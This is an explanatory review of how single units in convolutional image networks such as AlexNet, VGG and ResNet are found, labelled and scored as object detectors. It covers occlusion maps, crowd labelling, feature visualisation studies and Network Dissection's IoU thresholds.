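# Selecting middle-layer units of convolutional image networks as detectors of objects and scenes

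## What a unit is and what it means to use one as a detector

A convolutional neural network classifies an image by passing it through a stack of layers, each of which computes new patterns from the output of the layer before. Engineers choose the number and size of the layers. Training then adjusts millions of numerical weights until the scores at the end of the stack match the labels that people gave to a large set of photographs. Nobody specifies what the middle layers should compute, but when researchers examined them piece by piece, they found single units that responded strongly to things people have names for, such as table lamps, bicycle wheels or dogs. Such a unit can work as a detector. If the output of a lamp unit rises above some level, there is probably a lamp in the picture, and the position of the response shows roughly where it is.

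Such detectors are attractive partly because they need no separate training on objects. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) studied a network whose training images were labelled only with the names of scenes, such as "bedroom" or "art gallery", and had no boxes drawn around objects. By marking the regions where particular units were active, they could locate objects in the same pass that recognised the scene.

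Units may also help explain a network's decision. The same researchers took scene photographs in which people had outlined every object, and deleted the objects one at a time, least important first, until the network got the scene wrong. The bed was among the objects left at the end in 87% of the bedroom photographs. A unit that responds to beds therefore plausibly helps the network recognize bedrooms, but showing that the network depends on that unit requires a separate test.

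A more recent use is auditing, or checking whether a network gets its answers for acceptable reasons. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, found that the "ox" score of ResNet50, a deeper convolutional network than those of 2014, relied partly on units that detect palm trees and carts. When they generated pictures of an Indian person with a cart under palm trees but no ox, "ox" was among the network's top five answers for more than half of the pictures.

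### From an image to activation maps

Much of the early work on single units used AlexNet, the network described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012). A version of it had already won that year's main image-recognition contest. That version's five best guesses left out the correct label for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. AlexNet is long obsolete as a classifier, but it is small enough to follow step by step.

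The input is a grid of 224 × 224 pixels, each with three colour values. A filter in the first layer is a block of 11 × 11 × 3 weights. The network places the filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, and adds up the products and a constant. If the sum is negative, the network replaces it with zero. It then moves the filter four pixels along and repeats the calculation until it has covered the whole image. The resulting grid of 55 × 55 values is the filter's activation map. The first layer has 96 filters, so it produces 96 maps.

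The filter applies the same weights at every position, so a pattern that produces a high value in the top left of the image will produce much the same value in the bottom right. The network therefore does not need to learn to detect lamps separately in every place a lamp might stand, and the map shows where the pattern occurred.

Later layers repeat the operation on the stack of maps from the previous layer. After the first, second and fifth convolutional layers, AlexNet shrinks each map by keeping only the largest value in each 3 × 3 window, a step called max pooling.

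| Layer | Units | Activation map | Weights in one filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 55 × 55 | 11 × 11 × 3 |
| conv2 | 256 | 27 × 27 | 5 × 5 × 48 |
| conv3 | 384 | 13 × 13 | 3 × 3 × 256 |
| conv4 | 384 | 13 × 13 | 3 × 3 × 192 |
| conv5 | 256 | 13 × 13 | 3 × 3 × 192 |
| fc6 and fc7 | 4,096 each | a single value | every output of the layer before |

(The filters in conv2, conv4 and conv5 cover only half of the maps below them, because the designers had to split the network across two graphics processors.)

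In a convolutional layer, a unit is one of these filters together with the map it produces. The fifth convolutional layer, conv5, thus has 256 units. Each has 1,728 weights and gives 169 values per image, and one step across its map corresponds to 16 pixels in the photograph. Some studies read the same 256 units after pooling has shrunk the maps to 6 × 6, and call the layer pool5. The fully connected layers, fc6 and fc7, have no maps, so each neuron combines everything in the layer before and gives one number for the whole image. The original paper counts every position on every map as a separate neuron, which is how it reaches a total of 650,000.

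### The image collections

What a unit appears to respond to depends on the pictures researchers show the network, and a few collections recur. ImageNet holds over 15 million photographs in roughly 22,000 categories, but most networks in this literature learned from a subset of 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories, many of them animals. Places contains scenes, and the version Zhou and colleagues used has 2.4 million images in 205 categories. They also used 8,220 scene photographs from the SUN database in which people had outlined the objects. CUB-200-2011 contains nearly 12,000 photographs of 200 bird species, with parts such as the beak and tail marked. For *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) merged five older collections into Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts, from colours to whole scenes, with most examples marked pixel by pixel.

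### What changes from early to late layers

A value's receptive field is the region of the image that can affect it. Receptive fields grow from layer to layer. In AlexNet, they are squares 19 pixels wide after the first pooling step, which is too small for most objects, and 195 pixels wide after the last, which covers most of the picture.

What units detect also changes with depth. According to Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, the 96 filters of the first layer detect edges, fine or coarse stripes and colour contrasts. When Bau and colleagues matched units with the concepts in Broden, they found mostly colour and texture detectors in conv1 and conv2, and more detectors of objects and object parts in conv5.

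Late layers also depend more on what the network learned to do. Zhou and colleagues compared two copies of AlexNet, one trained on ImageNet and the other on Places. They ran about 200,000 images through both, roughly half showing objects and half showing scenes, and noted which 100 images activated each layer most. In the second pooling layer, object images made up 55% of the top 100 for the ImageNet network and 47% for the Places network. In fc7, a late layer, they made up 78% and 24%.

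This makes conv5 a natural place to look for object detectors, because it is late enough in the network to contain them and still has a map that shows where they respond. Not every unit detects objects, though. Zhou and colleagues found that 115 of the 256 pool5 units in the Places network did not.

### Labelling a unit and retrieving a unit

Labelling means looking for the concept that best describes a given unit. Retrieval means looking for the unit that responds best to a given concept, such as "lamp". Most of the literature is about labelling. *LINE* (2026), for example, defines the task as assigning a text description to each unit in a layer. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives a general form that covers many methods. It treats a unit as a function that maps an image to an activation, and a concept as a function that maps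 an image to the probability that the concept is present. Labelling then means choosing the concept whose values are most similar to the unit's. Dreyer and colleagues offer both labelling and retrieval, which they call "label" and "search".

Labelling and retrieval can use the same table of scores, with a row for each unit and a column for each concept. Labelling picks the concept with the highest score in a unit's row, while retrieval picks the unit with the highest score in a concept's column, so the two can give different results. Suppose unit A scores 0.12 for "window" and 0.10 for "lamp", while unit B scores 0.02 for "window" and 0.06 for "lamp". Labelling assigns "window" to A and "lamp" to B, but retrieval for "lamp" returns A because its lamp score is higher than B's.

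Some procedures combine the two. *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (2025) describes a method that labels every unit, keeps those with the wanted label, and picks the closest match among them. To find the rug among four pictures, for example, it chooses the picture that activates that unit most. With the invented scores above, this method would return B, because A was labelled a window unit and excluded. B responds less to lamps than A does, but also less to windows, so whether it is the better detector depends on how many windows appear in the pictures it will be used on.

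Labelling can also leave a concept with no unit or with far too many. In ResNet50, Dreyer and colleagues found over a hundred units related to dogs but none for the cattle breeds Angus and Hereford. Retrieval, by contrast, always returns the highest-scoring unit, even when every unit in the layer is useless for the purpose. The score used to pick a unit is therefore not enough, and one must also count how often the unit is right.

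### Thresholds, hits and false alarms

Counting requires a yes-or-no answer. For a question about the whole image, a simple way to get one is to compare the largest value on the unit's map with a threshold. Images whose largest value is above the threshold count as "lamp", and the rest count as "no lamp".

The table below gives an invented example of a lamp unit used with the same threshold on three image collections. Prevalence is the share of images in a collection that contain a lamp.

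| | Living rooms | Whole houses | Web photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a lamp | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| of these, above the threshold | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Images without a lamp | 100 | 900 | 9,900 |
| of these, above the threshold | 5 | 45 | 495 |
| Prevalence | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| Recall | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Balanced accuracy | 77.5% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Precision | 92% | 57% | 11% |

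Recall is the share of lamp images on which the unit's activation is above the threshold, here 60 out of 100. The false-alarm rate is the same share for images without lamps, here 5%. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of lampless images below the threshold, here the average of 60% and 95%, or 77.5%. A unit whose activation is unrelated to lamps would score about 50%.

Precision is the share of images above the threshold that contain a lamp. It falls from 92% to 11% across the table although the unit has not changed, because lampless images supply more and more of the responses. With recall *r*, false-alarm rate *f* and prevalence *p*,

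precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Prevalence in real test collections can be lower than in the table's last column. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, tested AlexNet units on 721,536 ImageNet photographs, of which 1,241 showed monarch butterflies, a prevalence of 0.17%. On that collection, a butterfly unit with the recall and false-alarm rate in the table would have a precision of about 2%.

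Recall and the false-alarm rate stay fixed only while the images are of the same kind. If the new lampless pictures are full of candles and white vases, the false-alarm rate may well rise. Both rates also change with the threshold. Suppose a stricter threshold, applied to the whole houses, lets through only 20 of the lamp images and 3 of the others. Precision rises to 87%, but the unit now misses four in five of the lamp images. A unit can therefore have high precision among its strongest responses and still be a very poor detector overall.

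Researchers check whether a unit responds in the right place by making the same counts over pixels instead of images. The usual score is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the unit's active region and the marked object overlap, divided by the total area the two cover together.

### How selective a detector has to be

The figures in the table are not enough to decide whether the unit should be called a "lamp detector", which Gale and colleagues concede is partly a matter of terminology. One standard they consider reasonable is that, at some threshold, the unit should have more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms, so that recall and precision are both above one half. The invented unit meets this standard in living rooms and whole houses but not on web photographs, so whether a unit meets even this modest standard depends partly on the test images.

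The strictest standard for a detector is the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, which responds only to one specific, complex and meaningful stimulus, according to a definition by Gross quoted in *An extension of the localist representation theory*. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, recounts that Jerome Lettvin told a joke in a 1969 lecture at MIT about a surgeon who cured a patient of his troublesome mother by removing the brain cells that encoded her, and who then moved on to "grandmother cells". The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had already proposed a similar idea seriously, under the name "gnostic units".

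Researchers recording from the brains of epilepsy patients have since found cells that come close. In *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) review neurons that respond to a particular person in different photographs and to the person's written or spoken name. Yet one neuron that responded to Jennifer Aniston also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. They attribute such cases to associations from the patient's experience. They reject a 2025 proposal that some of these cells respond to shared visual features, partly because that study showed each picture only once.

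Under the strict standard, a unit in an artificial network detects a class only if every image of the class activates it more than any image outside the class, so that some threshold gives 100% recall with no false alarms. Gale and colleagues checked 5,210 units in AlexNet's last three hidden layers against the ImageNet classes and found none that met this standard.

Barwich points out that nobody settled whether a grandmother cell should respond to one's own grandmother or to any grandmother. The same question arises for units that detect lamps. Zhou and colleagues found that each of the six lamp units in the Places network responds to a particular type of lamp. Any one of these units will miss many lamps when scored against the word "lamp", even if it rarely misses lamps of its own type.

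## Finding the images and regions that make a unit fire

The usual first step in studying an unfamiliar unit is to run a large collection of images through the network and keep those that activate the unit most. If nearly all of them show lamps, the unit may be a lamp detector. But a photograph of a lamp usually shows a table and a wall too, and we can't tell from the images alone which of these raised the activation. In 2014 Zhou and colleagues therefore added a step that locates the response within each image, and another in which people name what the located regions have in common.

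### Covering parts of the image

The researchers ran their mixed collection of about 200,000 photographs through the Places and ImageNet networks and kept the top images for each unit. They made about 5,000 copies of each top image, each with a random 11 × 11 pixel patch in a different place on a grid with a step of 3 pixels.

They then ran all the copies through the network and recorded how much the unit's activation changed from its value on the untouched image. If a patch over the lampshade halves the activation and a patch over the wall changes nothing, the unit is responding to the lampshade. The changes at all the patch positions form a map of the regions that matter in that image.

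Lamps appear in different places in different photographs, so averaging the maps directly would blur them. Zhou and colleagues first shifted each map so that the unit's highest activation was at the centre. The average of the shifted maps shows the unit's actual receptive field, which was much smaller than the theoretical one in layers beyond the first. The table gives the field's width in pixels.

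| Layer | Theoretical | Measured, Places network | Measured, ImageNet network |
|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 | 17.9 |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 | 36.7 |
| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 | 51.1 |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 | 60.4 |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 | 70.3 |

The theoretical width counts every pixel that can affect a value, however slightly, while covering parts of the image shows which pixels change the value noticeably. At pool5, the theoretical square takes up about three quarters of the input image and the measured one about a tenth. A tenth of the image is a plausible size for a lamp or a dog's head, so a high value in the pool5 map locates an object much more precisely than the theoretical width suggests. The measured width varies a good deal between units, with a spread of about 20 pixels around the pool5 average.

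Covering small patches of an image can miss some regions that matter to the unit. If either half of a lampshade is enough to produce a high activation, covering a bit of one half will barely change the activation. The measured field is also an average over the unit's top images, so it describes the unit only when its response is strongest.

### Asking people what the images share

With the measured fields, Zhou and colleagues could cut each top image down to the regions where the unit was active. They showed 60 of these cut-out images per unit to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The worker first named the common theme in free text, without a list of terms to choose from, and then marked the images that did not fit it. Finally, the worker assigned the theme to one of six levels:

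- simple elements and colours, such as horizontal lines or blue
- materials and textures, such as wood
- regions and surfaces, such as road or grass
- object parts, such as a head or leg
- objects, such as a car or person
- scenes, such as a kitchen or corridor

To catch careless work, the researchers mixed in three images with strongly negative scores for the unit, and workers had to mark those as misfits before they could submit the task.

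A unit's precision is the share of its images that fit the theme. Zhou and colleagues required a precision of at least 75%, which allows up to 15 misfits among the 60 images, and about 60% of the units in each layer met this threshold. In both networks, the units that met it shifted with depth from simple elements and colours towards objects and scenes. The Places network had more object units than the ImageNet network, even though only the ImageNet network was trained on object labels. The ImageNet network had more units for object parts, with the largest share around conv4.

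A unit can score high on this precision fairly easily, because the same worker chose the theme and judged the fit, and a broad theme is easier to satisfy than a narrow one. For example, fifty photographs of dogs and ten of cats give a precision of 83% for "dog" and 100% for "animal". Themes that name common things also tend to score high, since most indoor photographs would fit "wall" whatever the unit responds to. The cut-outs reduce this problem, because a worker who sees only the active regions is less likely to name something in the background.

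### Which objects have units

The researchers matched the workers' free-text labels by hand with the object names in the SUN photographs to count the detectors for each kind of object. In the Places network, fifteen pool5 units detected buildings and nine detected people. The people units differed in the size and activity of the people they detected. Of the six lamp units, three detected ceiling lamps and one detected desk lamps. In the ImageNet network, 15 units detected dogs and several more detected parts of dogs. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the 115 pool5 units in the Places network that detected no object may reflect incomplete learning or may represent supplementary textures and parts.

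An object's frequency in the SUN photographs had a correlation of 0.54 with the number of units that detect it. Walls, for example, are the most frequent object, but far more units detect buildings. The researchers then used the outlines in SUN to find which object best identifies each type of scene, and counted how many types each object was best for. That count had a correlation of 0.84 with the number of units. Training on scenes therefore seems to produce detectors mainly for objects that distinguish types of scene, so a common but uninformative object may have no unit that detects it well.

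A correlation does not show that the network uses these objects. The deletion test comes closer to showing this. At the end of the test, the bed remained in 87% of the bedrooms. Zhou and colleagues first ran the test with regions drawn by a program, and the simplified art galleries usually kept the paintings. When they used outlines drawn by people instead, a bookcase remained in 96% of the bookstores, paintings in 81% of the art galleries and a carousel in 75% of the amusement parks. Size alone probably does not explain why the beds remained, because walls are also large and only 28% of the simplified bedrooms kept one. The test does not show which units carry the information about the bed.

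The researchers also compared the units' active regions with the outlined objects in SUN. The table lists the eight examples they show. Average precision summarises precision at every level of recall as the threshold falls, so unlike the workers' precision, it also reflects weaker responses.

| Object | IoU | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Bed | 24.6% | 81.1% |
| Building | 14.6% | 47.2% |
| Mountain | 11.3% | 47.6% |
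| Sofa | 10.8% | 36.2% |
| Fireplace | 5.3% | 22.9% |
| Wardrobe | 4.2% | 12.7% |
| Billiard table | 3.2% | 42.6% |
| Washing machine | 3.2% | 34.4% |

Zhou and colleagues call the performance of many units very high, which fits the bed unit better than the other seven. Some of the low scores have causes other than poor detection. A 6 × 6 map cannot follow the outline of a billiard table, so the unit's IoU would be modest even if it detected every table. Washing machines are much rarer than buildings, so an average precision of 34% is harder to reach for them. The wardrobe unit, however, is a poor detector by both measures.

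### Building an image for the unit

Instead of searching a collection, one can construct a picture that excites the unit. This technique, activation maximisation, goes back to work by Erhan and colleagues in 2009. If *a*(*x*) is the average of the unit's activation map for an image *x*, the aim is to find

*x*\* = arg max *a*(*x*),

the image with the highest activation. The search starts from random noise. At each step, the computer works out how a small change to each pixel would affect the activation, changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats the calculation on the new image.

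Without further constraints, this search tends to produce fine, noisy patterns that excite the unit but don't look like anything recognisable. *Probing the Probes* (2025), which applies the technique to combinations of units, compares these patterns to those in adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to mislead a network. A common remedy, which Olah and colleagues published in 2017, is to transform the image at random after each step, for instance by shifting or rotating it a little, so that only patterns that still excite the unit after such changes build up. Other methods penalise abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels or use some of the statistics of real photographs. Some use a second network that generates realistic pictures, but Görgün, Schiele and Fischer point out in *VITAL* (2025) that it is then unclear which features of the picture come from the unit and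 which from the generator.

The argument for synthesizing images is that photographs mix what makes a unit fire with what merely appears alongside it. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear in dogs' faces, so the photographs that activate a unit most strongly may not show whether it responds to the eye or to the whole face. A synthetic image could in principle contain the eye alone.

### Which kind of image helps people more

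Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested that argument in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* by asking people to predict how units in the image network Inception V1 (also known as GoogLeNet) would respond. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated a unit and nine that produced very low activation. They then chose which of two new photographs, one from each extreme, had the high activation, a task where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

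Participants were right 92% of the time with real reference photographs, which the researchers had included as a simple baseline, and 82% of the time with synthetic images made by the 2017 method. They were also more confident with the real images and answered almost four seconds faster. Experts on these networks did no better than lay people. Units that looked especially clear in earlier publications gave slightly better results than random ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

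The result may reflect people's ability to match pictures more than their understanding of units, because real references resemble real test photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want to know how units behave on real photographs. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) used a harder task in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, and the winner was less clear. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a 90 × 90 pixel patch over part of it. They placed the patch where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation.

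People chose correctly about 67% of the time with synthetic references, 66% to 67% with real photographs or mixtures, and 60% with no references. Always choosing the copy whose patch hides the less varied part of the picture, a rule that ignores the unit, scored 63%. So neither kind of image gave people much idea of which region drives a unit. This is a good reason to measure the region by covering parts of the image, as Zhou and colleagues did, rather than infer it by looking.

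Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the first task with 767 units from nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses. Real photographs were more helpful than synthetic images for every network. None of the newer networks had units easier to predict than those of GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014.

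*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) suggests that all the scores on this first task are too high. In one experiment, the top reference images were replaced with images from the middle of each unit's range, which give almost no information about the unit. Participants should have had to guess, but they still chose correctly in 60.0% of trials for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, a newer type of network that divides the image into patches. The low-activation references gave them another way to find the answer. If those images all show corn and one of the test photographs does too, the other photograph is probably correct.

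The flaw affects comparisons between networks most, because the size of the bonus differs between them. ResNet-50 beat the transformer by 83% to 80% in the 2023 study, but it falls behind when each score is compared with its own baseline. The advantage of real over synthetic images looks more reliable. In one condition of the experiments by Borowski and colleagues, participants saw a single top image and no low-activation images, so they could not use the shortcut. They were right 73% of the time with a real image and about 65% with a synthetic one.

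Colin and colleagues propose one test in which participants click where a feature will respond in a new image and another in which they describe the feature in words, instead of choosing between two photographs. They tried both tests on six vision transformers, using features that were combinations of units rather than single units. Median scores on the clicking test ranged from 71 to 86, with 50 being chance. Participants reported the most confidence in their descriptions for DINOv2, which had the lowest clicking score, so confidence about what a set of top images has in common is weak evidence of understanding it.

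Synthetic images have improved since the early comparisons. The method of Görgün and colleagues adjusts an image until the values it produces inside the network have the same distribution as those from real image patches that strongly activate the unit, instead of pushing the activation as high as possible. It also gives less weight to features that merely occur alongside the relevant one, such as the grass behind a bird's beak. In a test with 42 people and nine inner units of ResNet50, participants were right 95% of the time with this method, compared with 89% and 87% for two older synthetic methods. The test compared only synthetic images, so it does not overturn the finding in favour of photographs. Because the new images are modelled on a unit's top patches, they cannot reveal much that is missing from those patches.

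Another reason to start with photographs is that synthetic images can mislead. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, made synthetic images for the class units at the end of Inception V1 and followed them through the network. In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for a synthetic "cat" were hardly more similar to those for real cats than to those for unrelated classes, so the synthetic image evidently reached the cat unit by a different route. They also rewired the network so that the synthetic images for all of its class units showed whatever they chose, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Whoever supplies a network could therefore deceive an auditor who relies on such images. They recommend using synthetic images to form hypotheses, not to confirm them.

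### Why top images say little about weaker activations

Real top images also have an important limitation for detection, because they show only what a unit responds to most strongly. Suppose 10,000 of the 200,000 photographs contain a lamp, and all of a unit's top 60 images show lamps. A threshold just low enough to admit those 60 has perfect precision but a recall of 0.6%. To catch half the lamps, the threshold must admit at least 5,000 photographs, and the worker who named the unit has seen at most about 1% of them. The top images don't show whether the rest all contain lamps or include thousands of candles, vases and full moons.

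Geirhos and colleagues proved this point formally. Suppose someone knows a unit's highest and lowest activations, *M* and *m*, and the exact images that produce them, and wants to predict its activation on any other image. Always guessing the midpoint, (*M* + *m*)/2, can never be wrong by more than (*M* − *m*)/2. No rule can guarantee a smaller error, because for any rule there is a possible unit with the same extreme images and values on which the rule is wrong by at least that much for some image. This holds even if the person knows that a neural network computes the activations.

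This describes the worst case, and real units may be more predictable. A 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues gives some indication of how much more. For two versions of ResNet-50, they kept the same reference images but drew the test photographs from less extreme parts of the unit's range. At the 99th percentile, where only one photograph in a hundred has a higher activation, people's accuracy dropped sharply with real reference images and was close to chance with synthetic ones. Accuracy with real references fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Units that were easy to predict at the extremes were not reliably easy to predict at less extreme activations.

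In the lamp example, a threshold that catches half the lamps can be no higher than about the 97.5th percentile, which is inside the range where people's predictions had become much worse. Later tests on unselected images found units that had high precision on 60 top images but poor recall. Looking at images from several levels of activation, instead of only the highest, is a simple precaution. Even then, there may be no obvious threshold. Zimmermann and colleagues found that activations tapered off smoothly towards the top, with no separate peak for the strongest images, so choosing a sensible threshold requires images in which people have marked where the concept is.

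## Scoring every unit against marked images

Network Dissection (Bau et al., 2017) labels units by calculation instead of relying on workers to name them. It compares the region where each unit is active with the regions people have marked for each concept in a large set of images. The method can cover layers with thousands of units because the network needs no further training and nobody has to look at each unit's top images.

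### The calculation

The researchers first ran the 63,305 images of Broden through the network and stored every unit's activation maps. For each unit they set a threshold *T* so that only 0.5% of its values, counted over all positions in all images, lie above it:

P(*a* > *T*) = 0.005.

A conv5 unit in AlexNet produces 169 values per image, or about 10.7 million for the whole collection. About 53,500 of these exceed the unit's threshold, which is fewer than one per image on average.

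Next, they enlarged each map to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between neighbouring values with weighted averages. The pixels where the enlarged map reaches *T* form the active region *M*(*x*) in image *x*. If *L*(*x*) is the set of pixels marked with a concept, the unit's score for that concept is

IoU = Σ |*M*(*x*) ∩ *L*(*x*)| / Σ |*M*(*x*) ∪ *L*(*x*)|,

where the bars stand for a number of pixels and both sums run over the images before the division. Suppose a unit is active on 400 pixels of a photograph, a lamp covers 1,000, and 300 pixels belong to both. The union is 1,100 pixels, so the IoU for this photograph alone would be 27%. If the unit is also active on 500 pixels of a photograph without a lamp, the intersection stays at 300 but the union grows to 1,600, and the IoU falls to 19%. A missed lamp would lower it in the same way.

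The sums leave out images that have no marks for that kind of concept. Broden's texture photographs, for example, have no outlined objects, so including them would lower the score of a unit that correctly responded to a dog in one of them.

A unit counts as a detector if its IoU with some concept is above 0.04. Its label is the concept with the highest IoU. To compare layers and networks, Bau and colleagues count "unique detectors", the different concepts that at least one unit detects, so ten units labeled "dog" add only one to the total.

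### The marked images

Broden's concepts fall into six kinds.

| Kind of concept | Concepts | Average images per concept | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 | ADE |
| Object | 584 | 491 | ADE, Pascal-Context |
| Part | 234 | 854 | ADE, Pascal-Part |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | OpenSurfaces |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | Describable Textures Dataset |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | assigned by computer |

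(The rows add up to more than 1,197 concepts, presumably because some words appear under more than one kind.)

To make the labels consistent, the researchers merged synonyms, dropped position words such as "left" and "top", and blocked 29 overly general synonyms, such as "machine" for "car". They kept only labels with at least ten images. A pixel can have several labels. For instance, a black pixel that the original collection marked as "left front cat leg" counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Scene and texture labels apply to the whole image.

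In the 2020 version of the method, described in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues marked the objects with a segmentation model, a separate network that assigns concepts to every pixel. This let them score units on any photographs, and they chose held-out images from Places365, a later version of the scene collection. They also raised the share of pixels in the active region from 0.5% to 1%.

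However, the model makes many mistakes. Its own average IoU is 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. A unit can score lower because the model missed an object, and it may also score higher by making the same errors as the model.

The list of concepts grew to 1,825, mostly because the researchers began counting the top, bottom, left and right halves of the box around each of the 335 objects as parts. These halves make up 1,340 of the 1,452 parts in the 2020 version, so its part counts are not comparable with those from Broden.

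### What an IoU of 0.04 means

Let the active region cover a share *r* of all pixels and the concept a share *c*, and let *o* be the share that belongs to both. Then IoU = *o* / (*r* + *c* − *o*), and an IoU of 0.04 requires

*o* = (*r* + *c*) / 26.

If *r* and *c* are both 1%, *o* is 0.077%, so only 7.7% of the active region has to lie on the concept. The unit can pass as a lamp detector even if more than 90% of its active pixels are not on lamps. This overlap is still well above chance, since a region placed at random would have 1% of its pixels on lamps. A unit that passes the cutoff is therefore associated with the concept, but much more weakly than the word "detector" suggests.

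The requirement changes with the size of the concept. The table assumes an active region of 1%, as in the 2020 version.

| Concept's share of all pixels | Share of the active region that must lie on it | Share of the concept then covered | Highest possible IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | 4% | 100% | 0.04 |
| 0.1% | 4.2% | 42% | 0.10 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 1.00 |
| 5% | 23% | 4.6% | 0.20 |
| 10% | 42% | 4.2% | 0.10 |
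| 25% | 100% | 4% | 0.04 |

A concept that covers more than 25% of the pixels can never pass the IoU threshold, because even a region that lies entirely on it is too small to reach the threshold. With the 0.5% region used in 2017, the limit is 12.5%. This is most likely to affect walls, sky and buildings. Suppose walls cover 20% of the pixels and paintings 1%, and a unit has nine tenths of its active region on walls and one tenth on paintings. Its IoU is 0.045 for "wall" and 0.053 for "painting", so Network Dissection labels it a painting detector.

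Very small or rare objects have the opposite problem. The threshold gives every unit an active region of the same total size, so even a unit that found every electric socket perfectly would also be active on many other pixels. If sockets cover less than 0.04% of the pixels, that unit cannot pass.

An IoU is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much of the images the concept covers. One unit in the 2020 study has an IoU of 9.0% for airplanes. If airplanes cover 0.1% of the pixels, the unit's region includes about 91% of all airplane pixels, but if they cover 1%, it includes only about 17%. (The same unit does much better when it only has to tell whether an image contains an airplane.)

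In practice, scores are often close to the cutoff. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) applied the 2017 procedure to units from five networks and found average IoUs between 0.03 and 0.05 for the best-matching concept. In ResNet18, a smaller network of the same family as ResNet50, an average of 14% of a unit's active region lay on the concept used to label it.

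*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the cutoff as surprisingly low and unexplained, and points out that even the best published examples reach only about 30%. Bau and colleagues had already reported that other cutoffs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. This supports using the cutoff to compare networks, but it doesn't help determine whether a particular unit detects lamps.

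*Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models* (2021) keeps the 0.04 cutoff for chest X-rays, including a collection in which boxes mark eight diseases. It too treats only the comparison between models as meaningful. A box around a diseased lung may take up much more of the image than a lamp does, so the same cutoff sets a different standard for X-rays.

### Which networks and layers have the most detectors

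The 2020 study used VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, trained on Places365. The 512 units in the last convolutional layer match 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, the units match 28 objects, 25 parts, 9 materials and 8 colours. The number of parts peaks in that earlier layer, but it is only three higher than in the last layer, while the number of objects nearly doubles between the two. The best unit for a part may therefore lie slightly earlier than the best unit for an object.

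The training task also matters. *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations* (Zhou, Bau and Torralba, 2017) counted the object detectors in the last convolutional layers of four networks.

| Network | Training images | Units that detect objects | Different objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 49 | 21 |
| AlexNet | Places | 81 | 40 |
| ResNet | ImageNet | 858 | 75 |
| ResNet | Places | 774 | 84 |

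Training on scenes produces detectors for more kinds of object in both networks. The ResNet trained on ImageNet has more object units than the one trained on scenes, but they detect fewer kinds of object, partly because so many of them detect dogs. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* claims that only a small fraction of ResNet's units pass the cutoff. That is hard to reconcile with these counts, since about 40% of the 2,048 units in ResNet's last convolutional layer pass even when only object detectors are counted.

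*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the method, ranks ResNet first by number of unique detectors, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. The researchers acknowledge that this measure may favour large networks. In the table, the Places version of AlexNet has one detected object for every 6 units, and ResNet has one for every 24. When the researchers divided the detector counts by the number of units, VGG came first.

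Adding units to a layer produces more unique detectors, but only up to a point. Zhou and colleagues removed AlexNet's fully connected layers and tripled the number of conv5 units to 768, which produced many more unique detectors at nearly the same accuracy. Increasing the number to 1,024 or 2,048 added few new concepts. They suggest that AlexNet may have reached its capacity for separating concepts, or that further concepts may not help it classify scenes.

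They also tested 12 networks trained without human labels, on tasks such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from images or predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. These had many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network that learned to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, as one would expect, since its input had no colour. The network that predicted sound had some units that detected people and cars, which make noise.

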